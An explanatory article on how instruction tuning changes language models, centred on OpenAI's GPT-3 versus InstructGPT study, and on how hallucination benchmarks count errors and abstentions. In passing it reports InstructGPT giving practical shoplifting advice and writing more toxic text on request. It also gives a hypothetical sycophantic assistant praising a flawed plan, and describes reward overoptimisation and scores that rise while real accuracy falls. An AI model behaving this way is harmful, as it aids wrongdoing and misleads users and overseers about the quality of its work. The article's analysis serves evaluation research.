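# Whether instruction tuning removes misuse and misalignment in language models, and how hallucination rates are measured

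## What instruction tuning does to a language model

Instruction tuning is the training that turns a language model from a program that continues text into an assistant that follows requests. Every widely used chatbot has gone through it. It comes after pretraining, a much longer stage in which the model is trained on trillions of words and word fragments. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training of an open family of models. Pretraining the largest model took about 47 days, and turning it into an assistant took about 9 more.

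Instruction tuning changes how a language model answers, how often it invents facts and which requests it refuses. Developers often call the result a safer model, but "safer" covers several properties that need separate tests.

### Predicting the next word

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Pretraining adjusts the model to make the token that actually came next in the training text slightly more probable. To produce text, software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that means "end of text" or the text reaches a length limit.

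Pretraining does not teach a model that a question calls for an answer. The *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of the RLHF Book, an online textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, gives the standard example. Asked for the capital of France, a model fresh from pretraining may continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) explains that this happens because one quiz question is usually followed by another in the model's training text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes a real, though hand-picked, case. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, OpenAI's GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories.

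A language model that has not yet been instruction-tuned is called a base model. It may well know a fact even if it doesn't give it when asked. For example, it might fail to answer "What is the capital of France?" but correctly complete "The capital of France is". Much of the effect of instruction tuning is therefore to change which knowledge a model shows and how easily it shows it.

Pretraining for recent base models can already include instruction data. Ettinger and colleagues put instructions with answers, and worked-out reasoning, into the later part of pretraining. In a trial run, the mixture containing this data raised the average score on their base-model tests from 48.8 to 50.7. Comparing such a base model with its tuned version therefore misses any effect of that early exposure.

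### One request through three stages

A user might ask a model what two adults and three children pay if adult tickets cost 18 euros and children pay half. The answer, 63 euros, can be checked. Tuning usually has three stages, and each would use this request differently.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on good example answers, such as "36 euros for the adults, 27 for the children, 63 together." A hired writer or, more often nowadays, another language model writes them. Training makes each token of the example answer more probable, given the question and the answer so far. It lowers the same quantity as pretraining, the sum of −log *p* over the tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. But only the answer's tokens count in the sum, so the model gets no practice in writing users' questions. SFT trains the model to match the example, including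 any mistakes in it. Ettinger and colleagues used 2,152,112 prompts at this stage for the version of Olmo 3 meant for ordinary chat.

Preference tuning needs a comparison. Suppose the model writes two replies that both reach 63 euros, one in two lines and one at the end of a page about railway fares, and a judge prefers the short one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people make many such judgements, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. It gives every reply a score *r*, and the gap between two scores stands for the chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B:

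P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two replies with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while a reply that leads by 2 points has about an 88% chance. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable. Ouyang and colleagues subtract a penalty from the score when the model drifts far from its SFT version, because training too hard for a high score produces replies that the reward model overrates. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model, as the engineers' overview *Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

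The preferences need not come from people. For many of the 259,922 prompts in their DPO data, Ettinger and colleagues used a large model's answer as the preferred one and a very small model's answer as the rejected one. For others, a language model judged the answers. Such judges tend to rate long answers higher, so in the conversational part of the data the team limited the difference in length between the two answers to 100 tokens. This stage rewards whatever the judge rates higher, which may include confident falsehoods that the judge fails to detect.

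Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs only the question and a way to check the result. The model attempts the ticket problem several times, and a program scores each attempt 1 if its final figure is 63 and 0 otherwise. Ettinger and colleagues use a version that weights each attempt by its score minus the average score of its group. If six of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.75, so each right attempt gets +0.25 and each wrong one gets −0.75. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every attempt gets 0, and the group is dropped because it provides no training signal. This is one reason SFT comes first. Verma trained a model to use a search engine and found that, before SFT, its queries were all malformed in the same way, so every attempt got the same score.

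A pleasing answer is less likely to sway a program than a person, but a program can check the wrong thing. In one of Verma's runs, the training score held at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The word "verifiable" can also be misleading. Of the 171,950 prompts in this stage of Olmo 3's chat version, nearly 50,000 were general conversation, for which a language model scored the responses.

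The stages affect different abilities differently. On a mathematics test, the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Olmo 3 scored 65.1 after SFT, 79.6 after preference tuning and 87.3 after RLVR. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, the same three checkpoints scored 16.5, 20.7 and 14.1.

### Broad and narrow senses of the term

Writers use "instruction tuning" in a narrow and a broad sense. The RLHF Book treats it as another name for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open training recipe, also uses the narrow sense when it describes the field as having moved "beyond instruction tuning" by adding preference tuning. Google uses the broad sense. The "Instruction-Tuning" section of its *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) covers learning from a larger model's outputs, as well as reinforcement learning with feedback from humans, code execution and known answers to mathematics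 problems. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) keeps the heading and the broad meaning.

From here on, "instruction tuning" means all the training that turns a base model into an assistant, which many developers call post-training. A "tuned model" has been through all of this training, while "SFT" refers only to the supervised stage. The distinction matters when someone reports that "instruction tuning" raised or lowered a rate, because a result for SFT alone may not hold after the later stages.

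### The chat template

A tuned model still continues text. *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers from Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models, starts from this point. The model receives a conversation as one long string of tokens, and the chat template is the set of markers that divides the string into turns.

When a user sends the ticket question, software adds a marker before it to open the user's turn and, in most templates, another after it to close the turn. The software may also put a system message with the developer's standing instructions before everything else. It usually ends the prompt with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. Tuning has made a helpful reply the most probable continuation after that marker. Without it, the model may continue the user's message. The reply ends when the model produces a closing marker. Gemma's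 base models finish with an end-of-text token and its tuned models with an end-of-turn token, so software that checks for the wrong one will not detect the end of the reply.

Templates can differ even between assistants built from the same base model. Hugging Face's guide shows two Mistral-7B assistants, built by different teams, that use different markers. Hugging Face warns that using the wrong markers makes performance drastically worse.

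Chat markers can also invalidate a measurement. When Ettinger and colleagues added special chat markers to the late pretraining data, the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0. The model could still do the arithmetic, but it printed the markers in its answers, which the scoring program mostly failed to read. When they used ordinary words instead of the markers, the score was 46.02. Formatting problems like this can accidentally produce a gap of that size when someone compares a base model with its tuned version.

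### Hallucination, misuse and misalignment

A hallucination is a plausible statement that is false or that the supplied text does not support. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if known. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. This is open-domain hallucination, a false statement about the world from the model's memory. A closed-domain hallucination is a statement that the supplied text does not support, such as when a summary of a lease mentions a pet deposit that is not in the lease.

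Misuse is harm that a person does with a model's help. A fraudster who has an assistant write a convincing fake message from a victim's bank is misusing it, even if the assistant follows its instructions exactly.

Misalignment is behaviour that neither the developer nor the user intended, with no malicious user involved. For example, a shop owner asks for a frank opinion of a business plan with an obvious hole in the budget, and the assistant praises the plan. Preference tuning could produce this if the judges used in training preferred answers that agreed with them. Some authors use the word more broadly. Ouyang and colleagues call next-word prediction a misaligned objective because predicting web pages is a different goal from following instructions helpfully and safely, and they count made-up facts among the results. Using separate terms for these problems makes it possible to ask which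 of them a given kind of training reduced.

Instruction tuning can make a model invent less but also make it easier to misuse, because the model follows instructions more closely for honest and dishonest users alike. It might add fewer inventions when told to summarize a lease from the lease alone, and also get better at imitating a bank's fraud department, including the greeting and reference number. Ouyang and colleagues found both effects in InstructGPT, their tuned version of GPT-3, which invented less when working from a supplied text and wrote more toxic text when told to. They concluded that better instruction-following makes a model easier to misuse.

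Developers now train models directly against misuse. About 110,000 of Olmo 3's SFT prompts, roughly 5%, come from safety datasets. This training affects which requests a model accepts, but it does not teach the model facts such as people's birthdays. A model that refuses every request from a fraudster may therefore still make up birthdays when other users ask for them.

### Calibration and abstention

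Some false answers come with a warning and some do not. Calibration is agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Collect all the answers that a model gives at 70% confidence: if it is well calibrated, 70% of them are right. If only half are, the model is overconfident. The confidence may be a figure that the model states or the probability that it assigns to its answer, and the two need not agree. (A standard formula condenses the gaps at all levels of confidence into one calibration error.)

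A model can be well calibrated and still know very little. For example, a model that knows nothing about a person and gives each of 365 dates an equal chance of being their birthday is perfectly calibrated, but it will nearly always be wrong if it has to name a date. In this case, the model helps the user by abstaining, which means declining to answer because it does not know. Developers often call this "refusal", the same word they use when a model declines a harmful request whose answer it may know. In the Gemma 4 report, for instance, Google describes training data that encourages hedging and refusals in order to reduce hallucination.

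Ordinary test scores don't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. A right answer usually earns one point, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns none, so a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points more on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues compare the models to students who bluff in an exam. This marking also makes Olmo 3's fall on PopQA, from 20.7 to 14.1, hard to interpret. The model may have replaced right answers with false ones or with admissions of ignorance, and the difference would matter a great deal to a user.

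To judge what tuning did to a model, evaluators therefore need to measure hallucination before and after tuning, and check which risks of misuse and misalignment remain in the tuned model. Measuring hallucination requires a test that suits the intended use, a grader that separates false answers from abstentions, and a format that reveals the base model's knowledge. Evaluators can check for misuse risks by giving the tuned model requests a malicious user would make, and for misalignment by observing what it does when nobody has asked for anything harmful.

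## The first measured comparison, GPT-3 against InstructGPT

In January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT the default language model on its API, the service that gives customers' software access to its models. The announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), included a short table of safety scores, and Ouyang and colleagues published the full study in March. The two publications report hallucination, truthfulness, toxicity and bias for the same models before and after tuning. Some of these measures improved, some hardly changed, and toxicity depended on what the prompt asked for.

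### How OpenAI ran the comparison

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors using a screening test on flagging sensitive text and ranking answers. The contractors wrote example answers for SFT and ranked four to nine answers to each prompt for the reward model. SFT used about 13,000 prompts, ranking about 33,000 and reinforcement learning about 31,000. Contractors wrote most of the SFT prompts because customers rarely sent plain instructions to GPT-3. The reinforcement learning prompts all came from customers trying out an early InstructGPT.

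The team tuned models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters this way and compared them with untuned GPT-3 models of the same sizes. For the largest model, reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. OpenAI describes tuning as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had, because a model can't learn much that is new from so little training.

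The test set held 3,196 prompts, all from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. One customer often sends the same template many times with small changes, so the tuned model would have an unfair advantage if some copies were in the training data and others in the test set.

Contractors rated each answer's quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes/no questions about it, including whether it contained a hallucination. Ouyang and colleagues counted hallucinations only on closed-domain tasks, but their grading instructions also warn against unfounded additions on other tasks. For example, a model drafting a polite reply to an email should not add that the sender is busy now but free next weekend. They did not try to measure honesty, because that would mean comparing an answer with what the model believes, which they could not observe.

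Ouyang and colleagues tested GPT-3 both with the bare request and with a prefix of examples added to put it into an instruction-following mode. Two of the researchers spent an hour each looking for good prefixes, and the team used the one whose outputs the reward model scored highest. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time over GPT-3's answers to the bare request, but only 71% of the time over its answers with the prefix. Some of InstructGPT's advantage therefore came from GPT-3's failure to treat the bare request as a request. The test prompts may also have favoured InstructGPT, since customers had written them for an earlier version of it. The team checked this with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the preferences were similar.

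### Two hallucination rates for one model

Ouyang and colleagues give a hallucination rate of 41% for GPT-3 and 21% for InstructGPT. The table in OpenAI's announcement has a lower figure for InstructGPT and an extra column for the model that had only SFT:

| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-domain hallucination (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |
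| Toxicity (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Appropriate for a customer assistant (higher is better) | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |

Neither publication explains why one has 21% and the other 17.2%. Model size doesn't seem to account for the difference, because OpenAI's table combines results across model sizes, according to its caption, and the paper's chart of hallucination rates also averages over sizes.

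The difference may instead come from which model each source calls "InstructGPT". Ouyang and colleagues trained two versions with reinforcement learning. The plain version did worse on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. For the other version, they mixed pretraining text into the training, which recovered much of the loss. They use "InstructGPT" for the mixed version unless they specify otherwise, so the 21% should belong to it. The announcement's 17.2% could be the plain version's rate. The chart has a separate bar for each version, but the bars have no printed values to check this against.

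All three toxicity scores in the announcement match the scores in the paper's supplement for the 175-billion-parameter models alone, and InstructGPT's 0.196 is the mixed version's score (the plain version's is 0.205). GPT-3's average over the three sizes would be 0.225, not the announcement's 0.233. The caption is therefore wrong about which models the toxicity row covers, and it may be wrong about the hallucination row too. Citations of the study should name the publication each figure comes from. By either publication's figures, tuning cut the closed-domain hallucination rate by roughly half or a little more.

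### The supervised model made up the least

The SFT model had by far the lowest rate, at 7.8%. The rate was higher after reinforcement learning, at 17.2%, but still far below GPT-3's. It is hard to separate the effects of the two stages completely, because the SFT model in the table was not the exact starting point for reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues trained that SFT model for 16 passes through the example answers, but they started reinforcement learning from a model trained for only two passes, with some pretraining text mixed in. They do not report a hallucination rate for that starting model.

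One sample in the supplement shows how adding seemingly helpful details can count as hallucination. The prompt asked for a shopping list based on a stuffed zucchini recipe that gave an amount only for the cheese. The contractor's example answer only named nine ingredients. The largest InstructGPT listed eight zucchini, a pound of ground beef and eight ounces of mushrooms, and put a baking time and temperature above the list. The recipe did not include those amounts, the time or the temperature. GPT-3 wrote no list and continued the recipe with the same baking time. A shopper might well prefer InstructGPT's list to the contractor's. When contractors ranked answers for training, their instructions put helpfulness above truthfulness, which may have rewarded such additions. The study did not test this by varying the instructions.

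Answer length may also have contributed. The contractors' example answers to their own prompts averaged only 38 tokens, and a model that learns to write short answers has fewer chances to invent something. The yes/no label increases this effect, since a long answer with one invented detail counts the same as a short answer that is entirely made up. Length may also have affected the toxicity results. Human graders found the SFT model the least toxic, but its text also followed least naturally from the prompt, and Ouyang and colleagues thought it might be writing very short or degenerate responses.

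Contractors nevertheless preferred the largest InstructGPT to the SFT model of the same size about 73% of the time. So a model can be preferred overall even when it makes up more about the texts it is given. This doesn't show that people liked the made-up content, because the preference figure covers every kind of prompt, while the hallucination rate covers only closed-domain tasks.

### TruthfulQA and the choice of grader

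TruthfulQA tests open-domain hallucination with 817 questions about the world that people often answer with common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The main score is the share of answers that are both true and informative. OpenAI reported scores of 0.413 for InstructGPT and 0.224 for GPT-3. The SFT model, which invented the least when working from a text, scored 0.206, slightly below GPT-3.

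The size of InstructGPT's gain depended on the grader. In the supplement, language models trained to judge the answers classified 25.1% of the largest GPT-3's answers as true and informative, against 68.9% of InstructGPT's, when both were given an ordinary question-and-answer prompt. Ouyang and colleagues described the improvements in human evaluations as "small but significant". In their acknowledgements, they thank Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of TruthfulQA's creators, for pointing out that the automatic scores overstated the gains of the models trained with reinforcement learning.

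Automatic scoring put the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, ahead of GPT-3 with every prompt, while human grading put it slightly behind. In the March version of the paper, Ouyang and colleagues write that InstructGPT gives true and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3. In the later conference version, they write only "more often".

The supplement also has results for a prompt instructing the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain. TruthfulQA counts that reply as true but not informative. With this prompt, the automatic scoring rated 85.2% of the largest SFT model's answers as true, compared with 43.8% of GPT-3's. But only 20.6% were both true and informative, slightly fewer than GPT-3's 24.2%. The SFT model mostly avoided falsehoods by abstaining, so its truthfulness score alone would wrongly suggest a large gain in accuracy.

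### How much the hallucination rate covers

The 41% and 21% rates apply to only a small part of what customers used the models for. Among the ranking prompts, summarization made up 4.2%, closed question answering 2.6% and extracting information from a text 1.9%, or 8.7% in total. Generating new text accounted for 45.6%, and open questions, which a model must answer from memory, for another 12.4%. The study therefore doesn't show that GPT-3 had a 41% chance of inventing the answer when a customer asked for a historical date.

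Contractors marked 11.8% of the test set prompts as closed-domain, which would be about 380 prompts. If each prompt got one answer, a rate near 20% would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The gaps between GPT-3, the SFT model and InstructGPT are much larger than that. Pooling three model sizes increases the number of answers but hides any differences between large and small models.

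Human judgement adds more uncertainty. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, but that figure covers their judgements of answers in general, not the hallucination label specifically. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so they could not see where a second person would have disagreed. They also brought in a separate group who had produced no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate, which makes it less likely that InstructGPT had merely learned its trainers' tastes. However, the check concerned preferences and did not establish whether the new group would have found the same hallucinations.

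The label did not cover some made-up claims. The largest InstructGPT was asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. Its answer was that "some experts believe" this helps the brain to leave its altered state. The theories in the answer were made up, though it included a disclaimer that no hard evidence supported them. GPT-3's answer was no better. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT treated false premises as true because few training prompts contained any. They also found that it sometimes hedged too much on simple questions, perhaps because they had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain matters.

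### Toxicity and bias

To measure toxicity, the team gave the models 5,000 sentence openings from a public collection, RealToxicityPrompts, and had an automatic scorer rate how toxic the continuations were. They deliberately included many toxic openings, which inflates all the scores, so only the differences between models are informative. Each opening came with no instruction, with an instruction to be polite, respectful and unbiased, or with an instruction to use maximally biased and offensive language. These are the average scores for the 175-billion-parameter models:

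| Instruction | GPT-3 | SFT only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 only when the prompt asked it to be respectful. Human graders found the same pattern when they judged continuations of 1,729 openings with and without that instruction. When the prompt asked for offensive text, InstructGPT's toxicity score rose well above GPT-3's, and the 6-billion-parameter version scored even higher, at 0.512 against 0.261.

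The toxicity row in OpenAI's announcement contains the scores for the respectful instruction, but the table omits that condition, so a reader would reasonably conclude that InstructGPT was less toxic in ordinary use. The paper's claim of about 25% fewer toxic outputs also applies only to respectful prompts, but Ouyang and colleagues state that condition.

For bias, they used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she". They calculated the probability a model gives to each sentence, scaled so that the two probabilities *p* and *q* add up to 1, and then the entropy of the choice:

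H = −(*p* log₂ *p* + *q* log₂ *q*)

A model with no preference between the two sentences in a pair scores 1 bit, and one that favours either sentence by 90% to 10% scores 0.47. On Winogender, a set of pairs about gender and occupations, the largest GPT-3 averaged 0.735 and InstructGPT averaged 0.737. On CrowS-Pairs, which covers a wider range of stereotypes, the scores were 0.410 and 0.413, so tuning made almost no difference on either set. When the prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT's scores fell to 0.696 on Winogender and 0.243 on CrowS-Pairs, both below GPT-3's, which means more bias by this measure.

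Entropy is a crude measure, though, because it ignores which sentence the model rates as more likely. A model that makes nearly every mechanic a woman gets the same score as one that makes nearly every mechanic a man. Ouyang and colleagues thought the tuned models might be more certain of their choices, stereotyped or not.

### Harmful requests

The customers' prompts revealed little about misuse. Contractors also recorded whether answers contained sexual or violent content, encouraged abuse or denigrated a protected group such as a religious minority. Both GPT-3 and InstructGPT gave such answers too rarely to show a difference. Early in the project, contractors had marked answers as "potentially harmful", but the team dropped this label because it required too much guessing about how someone would use the text. A low rate of harmful answers to ordinary customers is weak evidence about how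 a model would respond to a malicious user.

In a more telling sample from the supplement, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 replies with more questions like it, including how to get away with murder. InstructGPT answers with a paragraph of practical advice for shoplifting. GPT-3 continued the prompt instead of answering it, which also made it unhelpful with harmless requests. Instruction tuning removed that obstacle for both kinds of request.

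Ouyang and colleagues attribute InstructGPT's answer to their training instructions. Contractors ranking answers for training had to put helpfulness to the user first, even if the request was harmful, but in the final evaluations they had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The team said the evaluation priorities reflected what they really cared about. Training a model to be harmless against a user's wishes would have required difficult design decisions, which they left for later work.

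According to "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", perhaps InstructGPT's greatest limitation is that it usually follows instructions even when this could cause real harm. The paper also says that better instruction-following makes misuse easier, such as producing convincing misinformation and hateful or abusive content. OpenAI made the same point in its announcement and called reliable refusal an open research problem. In the meantime, it reviewed customers' applications before launch, filtered unsafe outputs and monitored for misuse.

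Ouyang and colleagues suggested that the same training methods could teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but warned that it might then refuse innocent ones too. Later developers did train their models to refuse, so InstructGPT's compliance with the would-be shoplifter doesn't show how current assistants respond.

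## Choosing a hallucination test

Before measuring hallucination, an evaluator has to decide which kind of error to count. A letting agency's assistant for tenants, for example, could misreport a lease it was given, which is a closed-domain error, or give the wrong legal notice period from memory, which is an open-domain error. A low rate of one is weak evidence about the other, as the SFT model's results in OpenAI's InstructGPT study showed.

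HalluLens (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests, has other names for these errors, calling a conflict with the supplied text "intrinsic" and a conflict with the model's training data "extrinsic". Some researchers who study summaries instead call an error intrinsic if it contradicts the document and extrinsic if it adds something the document lacks. Two papers that report an "extrinsic hallucination rate" may therefore have counted different things.

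Comparing a model before and after tuning also requires a test that works on base models, which rules out some of the most popular tests.

### Faithfulness to a supplied document

The best-known public ranking of this kind comes from Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents. Each model receives an article and a fixed instruction to summarize it. A detection model called HHEM compares the summary with the article and scores it from 0 to 1. Vectara counts every summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination, so the published rate is a share of summaries, not of statements. The current collection has more than 7,700 articles from fields such as law, medicine and finance, according to Plushcap's *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard*. The articles range from 50 to 24,000 words, according to DEV.co's *Hallucination Leaderboard*.

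An error here is any claim the article does not support, even a true one. If an article mentions Canberra and the summary adds that Canberra is the capital of Australia, a strict grader counts a hallucination, though few readers would object. A summary that repeats a mistake in the article counts as faithful. Omissions don't count as errors, so a model could score very well by copying the first two sentences of every article.

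Hallucination detectors also make mistakes. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested popular detectors on answers that models had drawn from documents and found ample room for improvement. Asking a language model to judge the answers worked about as well as more specialized methods. Detector errors matter most when the true hallucination rate is low. If a detector wrongly flags one sound summary in a hundred, a model that never hallucinates will have a measured hallucination rate of 1%.

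Google's FACTS suite (2025) includes a document test, called Grounding, with more varied requests, such as explaining or comparing parts of a long text. Language models judge first whether each response addresses the request, then whether the document supports everything in it. A response that stays faithful to the document by avoiding the question fails. The suite's three other parts test memory, the use of a search tool and answering questions about images. Google averages all four parts into one score, so readers interested in documents need to look up the Grounding score separately.

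Base models are badly suited to summarization tests. Guo and Tan (2026), in *Lost in Diffusion*, ran three HalluLens tests on base models but left out summarization because it relies on a skill that models usually learn in SFT. A base model may well continue the article instead of summarizing it. The continuation would contain many claims that the article doesn't support, and a detector would record a hallucination even though the model never attempted a summary.

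### Short factual questions

The simplest way to test a model's memory is to ask it questions with one short, checkable answer, without giving it a document to consult. OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024) has 4,326 such questions, and its grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Google's SimpleQA Verified (2025) is a 1,000-question subset with duplicates removed and wrong reference answers corrected. PopQA (2022), on which Olmo 3's score fell after its last training stage, takes its questions from a database of facts and includes a measure of how well known each subject is, so a tester can see whether errors are more common on obscure subjects. Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience covers professional fields and deducts points for wrong answers. The equivalent test in HalluLens is PreciseWikiQA, which generates its questions from Wikipedia pages.

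A good test of this kind counts only wrong answers as errors and records abstentions separately. A model can have a low error rate and still abstain often. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model's results on ECLeKTic, a multilingual test of factual knowledge. Mythos Preview was wrong on 12.1% of the questions, the lowest share of the models compared, but it answered "Unsure" to 55.2%.

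These tests are easy to grade and repeat, but they don't measure errors in longer answers. Their questions are also harder than ordinary ones. SimpleQA consists mostly of questions that OpenAI's models had already answered wrongly, so a model that gets half of them wrong may still answer most of its users' questions correctly.

The most suitable kind of test for base models puts a few solved questions before the real one. The model continues the pattern, and software keeps the first line of the output. The main risk is misgrading text that isn't an answer. Guo and Tan recorded refusals on 28.72% of PreciseWikiQA questions for the base version of Meta's Llama-3-8B, although models usually learn to decline during tuning. Some of those recorded refusals may have been text that didn't address the question.

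### Long answers, claim by claim

A biography or an explanation can be mostly right, so marking the whole answer right or wrong loses a lot of information. FActScore (Min and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that most later tests follow. A language model splits the answer into single claims, and the grader checks each one against a source, which for FActScore is Wikipedia. For example, the sentence "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1905" contains at least four claims: the place of birth, the year of birth, the prize and the year of the prize. Wikipedia supports all but the last, since she won in 1903.

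The claim-level hallucination rate is the share of claims for which the grader finds no support, and the answer-level rate is the share of answers that contain at least one such claim. Two models can have the same rate on one measure and different rates on the other. Suppose a model writes 100 answers of 20 claims each, and every answer contains 3 unsupported claims. Its claim-level rate is 15% and its answer-level rate is 100%. Another model writes 85 flawless answers and 15 that are entirely invented, all of the same length. Both of its rates are 15%. The first model would suit someone who checks every detail anyway, while users of the second would usually get a reliable answer but occasionally get a complete fabrication.

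The claim rate also depends on how finely the grader splits the answer into claims. If the grader merges the 20 claims into 10 longer ones, and each of the three errors falls in a different one, the rate doubles to 30%. A model can also lower its rate by adding true but trivial claims. Adding 20 of these to the original 20 lowers the rate to 7.5%, with the same three errors.

Very short answers are the opposite problem, because a model that states only one safe fact gets a perfect claim rate. LongFact (Wei and colleagues, 2024), a set of prompts for long answers on 38 topics, came with a measure that addresses this, and with an automatic grader that checks each claim through web search. The measure combines precision *P*, the share of claims with support, with recall *R*, the number of supported claims divided by a target *K* and capped at 1:

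F1@K = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

LongWiki, the long-answer test in HalluLens, asks about subjects from Wikipedia and sets *K* at 32. The answer with 17 supported claims out of 20 has a precision of 0.85, a recall of 17/32, or 0.53, and a score of 0.65. An answer with only four claims, all supported, has perfect precision but a recall of 0.125 and a score of 0.22. Choosing *K* means judging how much a user wants to read. If the user wanted two sentences, a target of 32 facts gives the higher score to an answer that is too long.

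An unsupported claim can still be true, since Wikipedia, for example, may not mention a minor politician's first job. Checking against the whole web reduces this problem but brings in unreliable pages.

More recent tests are designed to make checking cheaper and questions fresher. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) draws subjects at random from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things. The model has to write about 200 words on each subject and include three specified facts, such as Robin Williams's occupation, place of birth and children. A filter looks for abstentions and compares the answer with the subject's Wikipedia description to catch answers about the wrong person or thing. If the answer passes, further checks look for the three facts. The filter agreed with human judgement 79.19% of the time, and the fact checks agreed 87.74% of the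 time.

The test checks only three facts individually, so it could miss an invented award elsewhere in the 200-word answer. It also marks a fact wrong if the answer leaves it out, so the score mixes omissions with hallucinations. A claim-splitting test keeps the two separate.

A long-answer test can work on a base model, because encyclopedia articles are common in pretraining data and a suitable opening will get the model to write one. But the model may keep writing after the article ends. The tester has to fix a length or a stopping rule and apply it to both models, or the base model's hallucination rate will include claims from the text that follows the article.

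### Invented subjects and false premises

The only correct response to some questions is to say that they have no answer. NonExistentRefusal, also in HalluLens, tests models with questions about things that do not exist, such as a made-up animal or medicine. If the model describes the thing as though it were real, the grader counts a false acceptance. False-premise questions are similar, but they contain a false assumption, as in the question to InstructGPT about why people should eat socks after meditating.

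Grading answers about an invented medicine is easier than grading a long answer, because the grader doesn't have to check any details. Once a model accepts the medicine as real, everything it adds about dosage is made up. The tester does have to make sure that the name is unused, since a random combination of syllables may turn out to be the name of a small company.

A model can score well on a test about invented subjects by declining too often, and one that claims never to have heard of anything would score perfectly. The tester should therefore mix in real but obscure subjects and report how many of those the model also refuses to describe. The test is also a poor measure of how accurate the model is on subjects it does recognize.

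These tests can be run on base models, but the results are hard to interpret. In pretraining text, a sentence that introduces a plant by name is usually followed by facts about the plant, so a base model tends to supply facts too. A large improvement after tuning may come entirely from the model learning to decline to answer, with no change in what it knows.

### Prompts that resemble real use

Developers can see what people actually ask their models, and OpenAI uses this to test for factual errors. The chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, from the launch of GPT-5 in 2025, has results for four of its models on production traffic, with web browsing switched on:

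| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5 (main) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The second column counts only major errors, so it is much more lenient than the answer rate in the 20-claim example. The thinking version of GPT-5 made 7.2 correct claims per answer, and 4.5% of its claims were incorrect, which works out to about one incorrect claim for every three answers. Yet fewer than one answer in twenty contained a major error, so most of the errors must have been minor or have occurred together in a few bad answers. The published rate therefore depends greatly on where a grader draws the line between major and minor errors.

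Later figures for the same model are quite different. AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%*, citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, reports that 1.1% of claims from the thinking version of GPT-5 were incorrect and 7.3% of its answers had a major error. The first rate had fallen by three quarters and the second had risen by half. The prompts, the grader, the tools or the version of the model must have changed in between, so figures are comparable only within the same card.

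OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a harder test, which uses anonymized ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. The new model answers the same prompts, and OpenAI measures how often its response contains any error and how often it repeats the one the user reported. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at settings that leave little time for reasoning. OpenAI expects these error rates to be much higher than those in ordinary use, because it chose conversations in which hallucination was likely. The table of contents of OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October for GPT-6.1 Terra, still lists the test.

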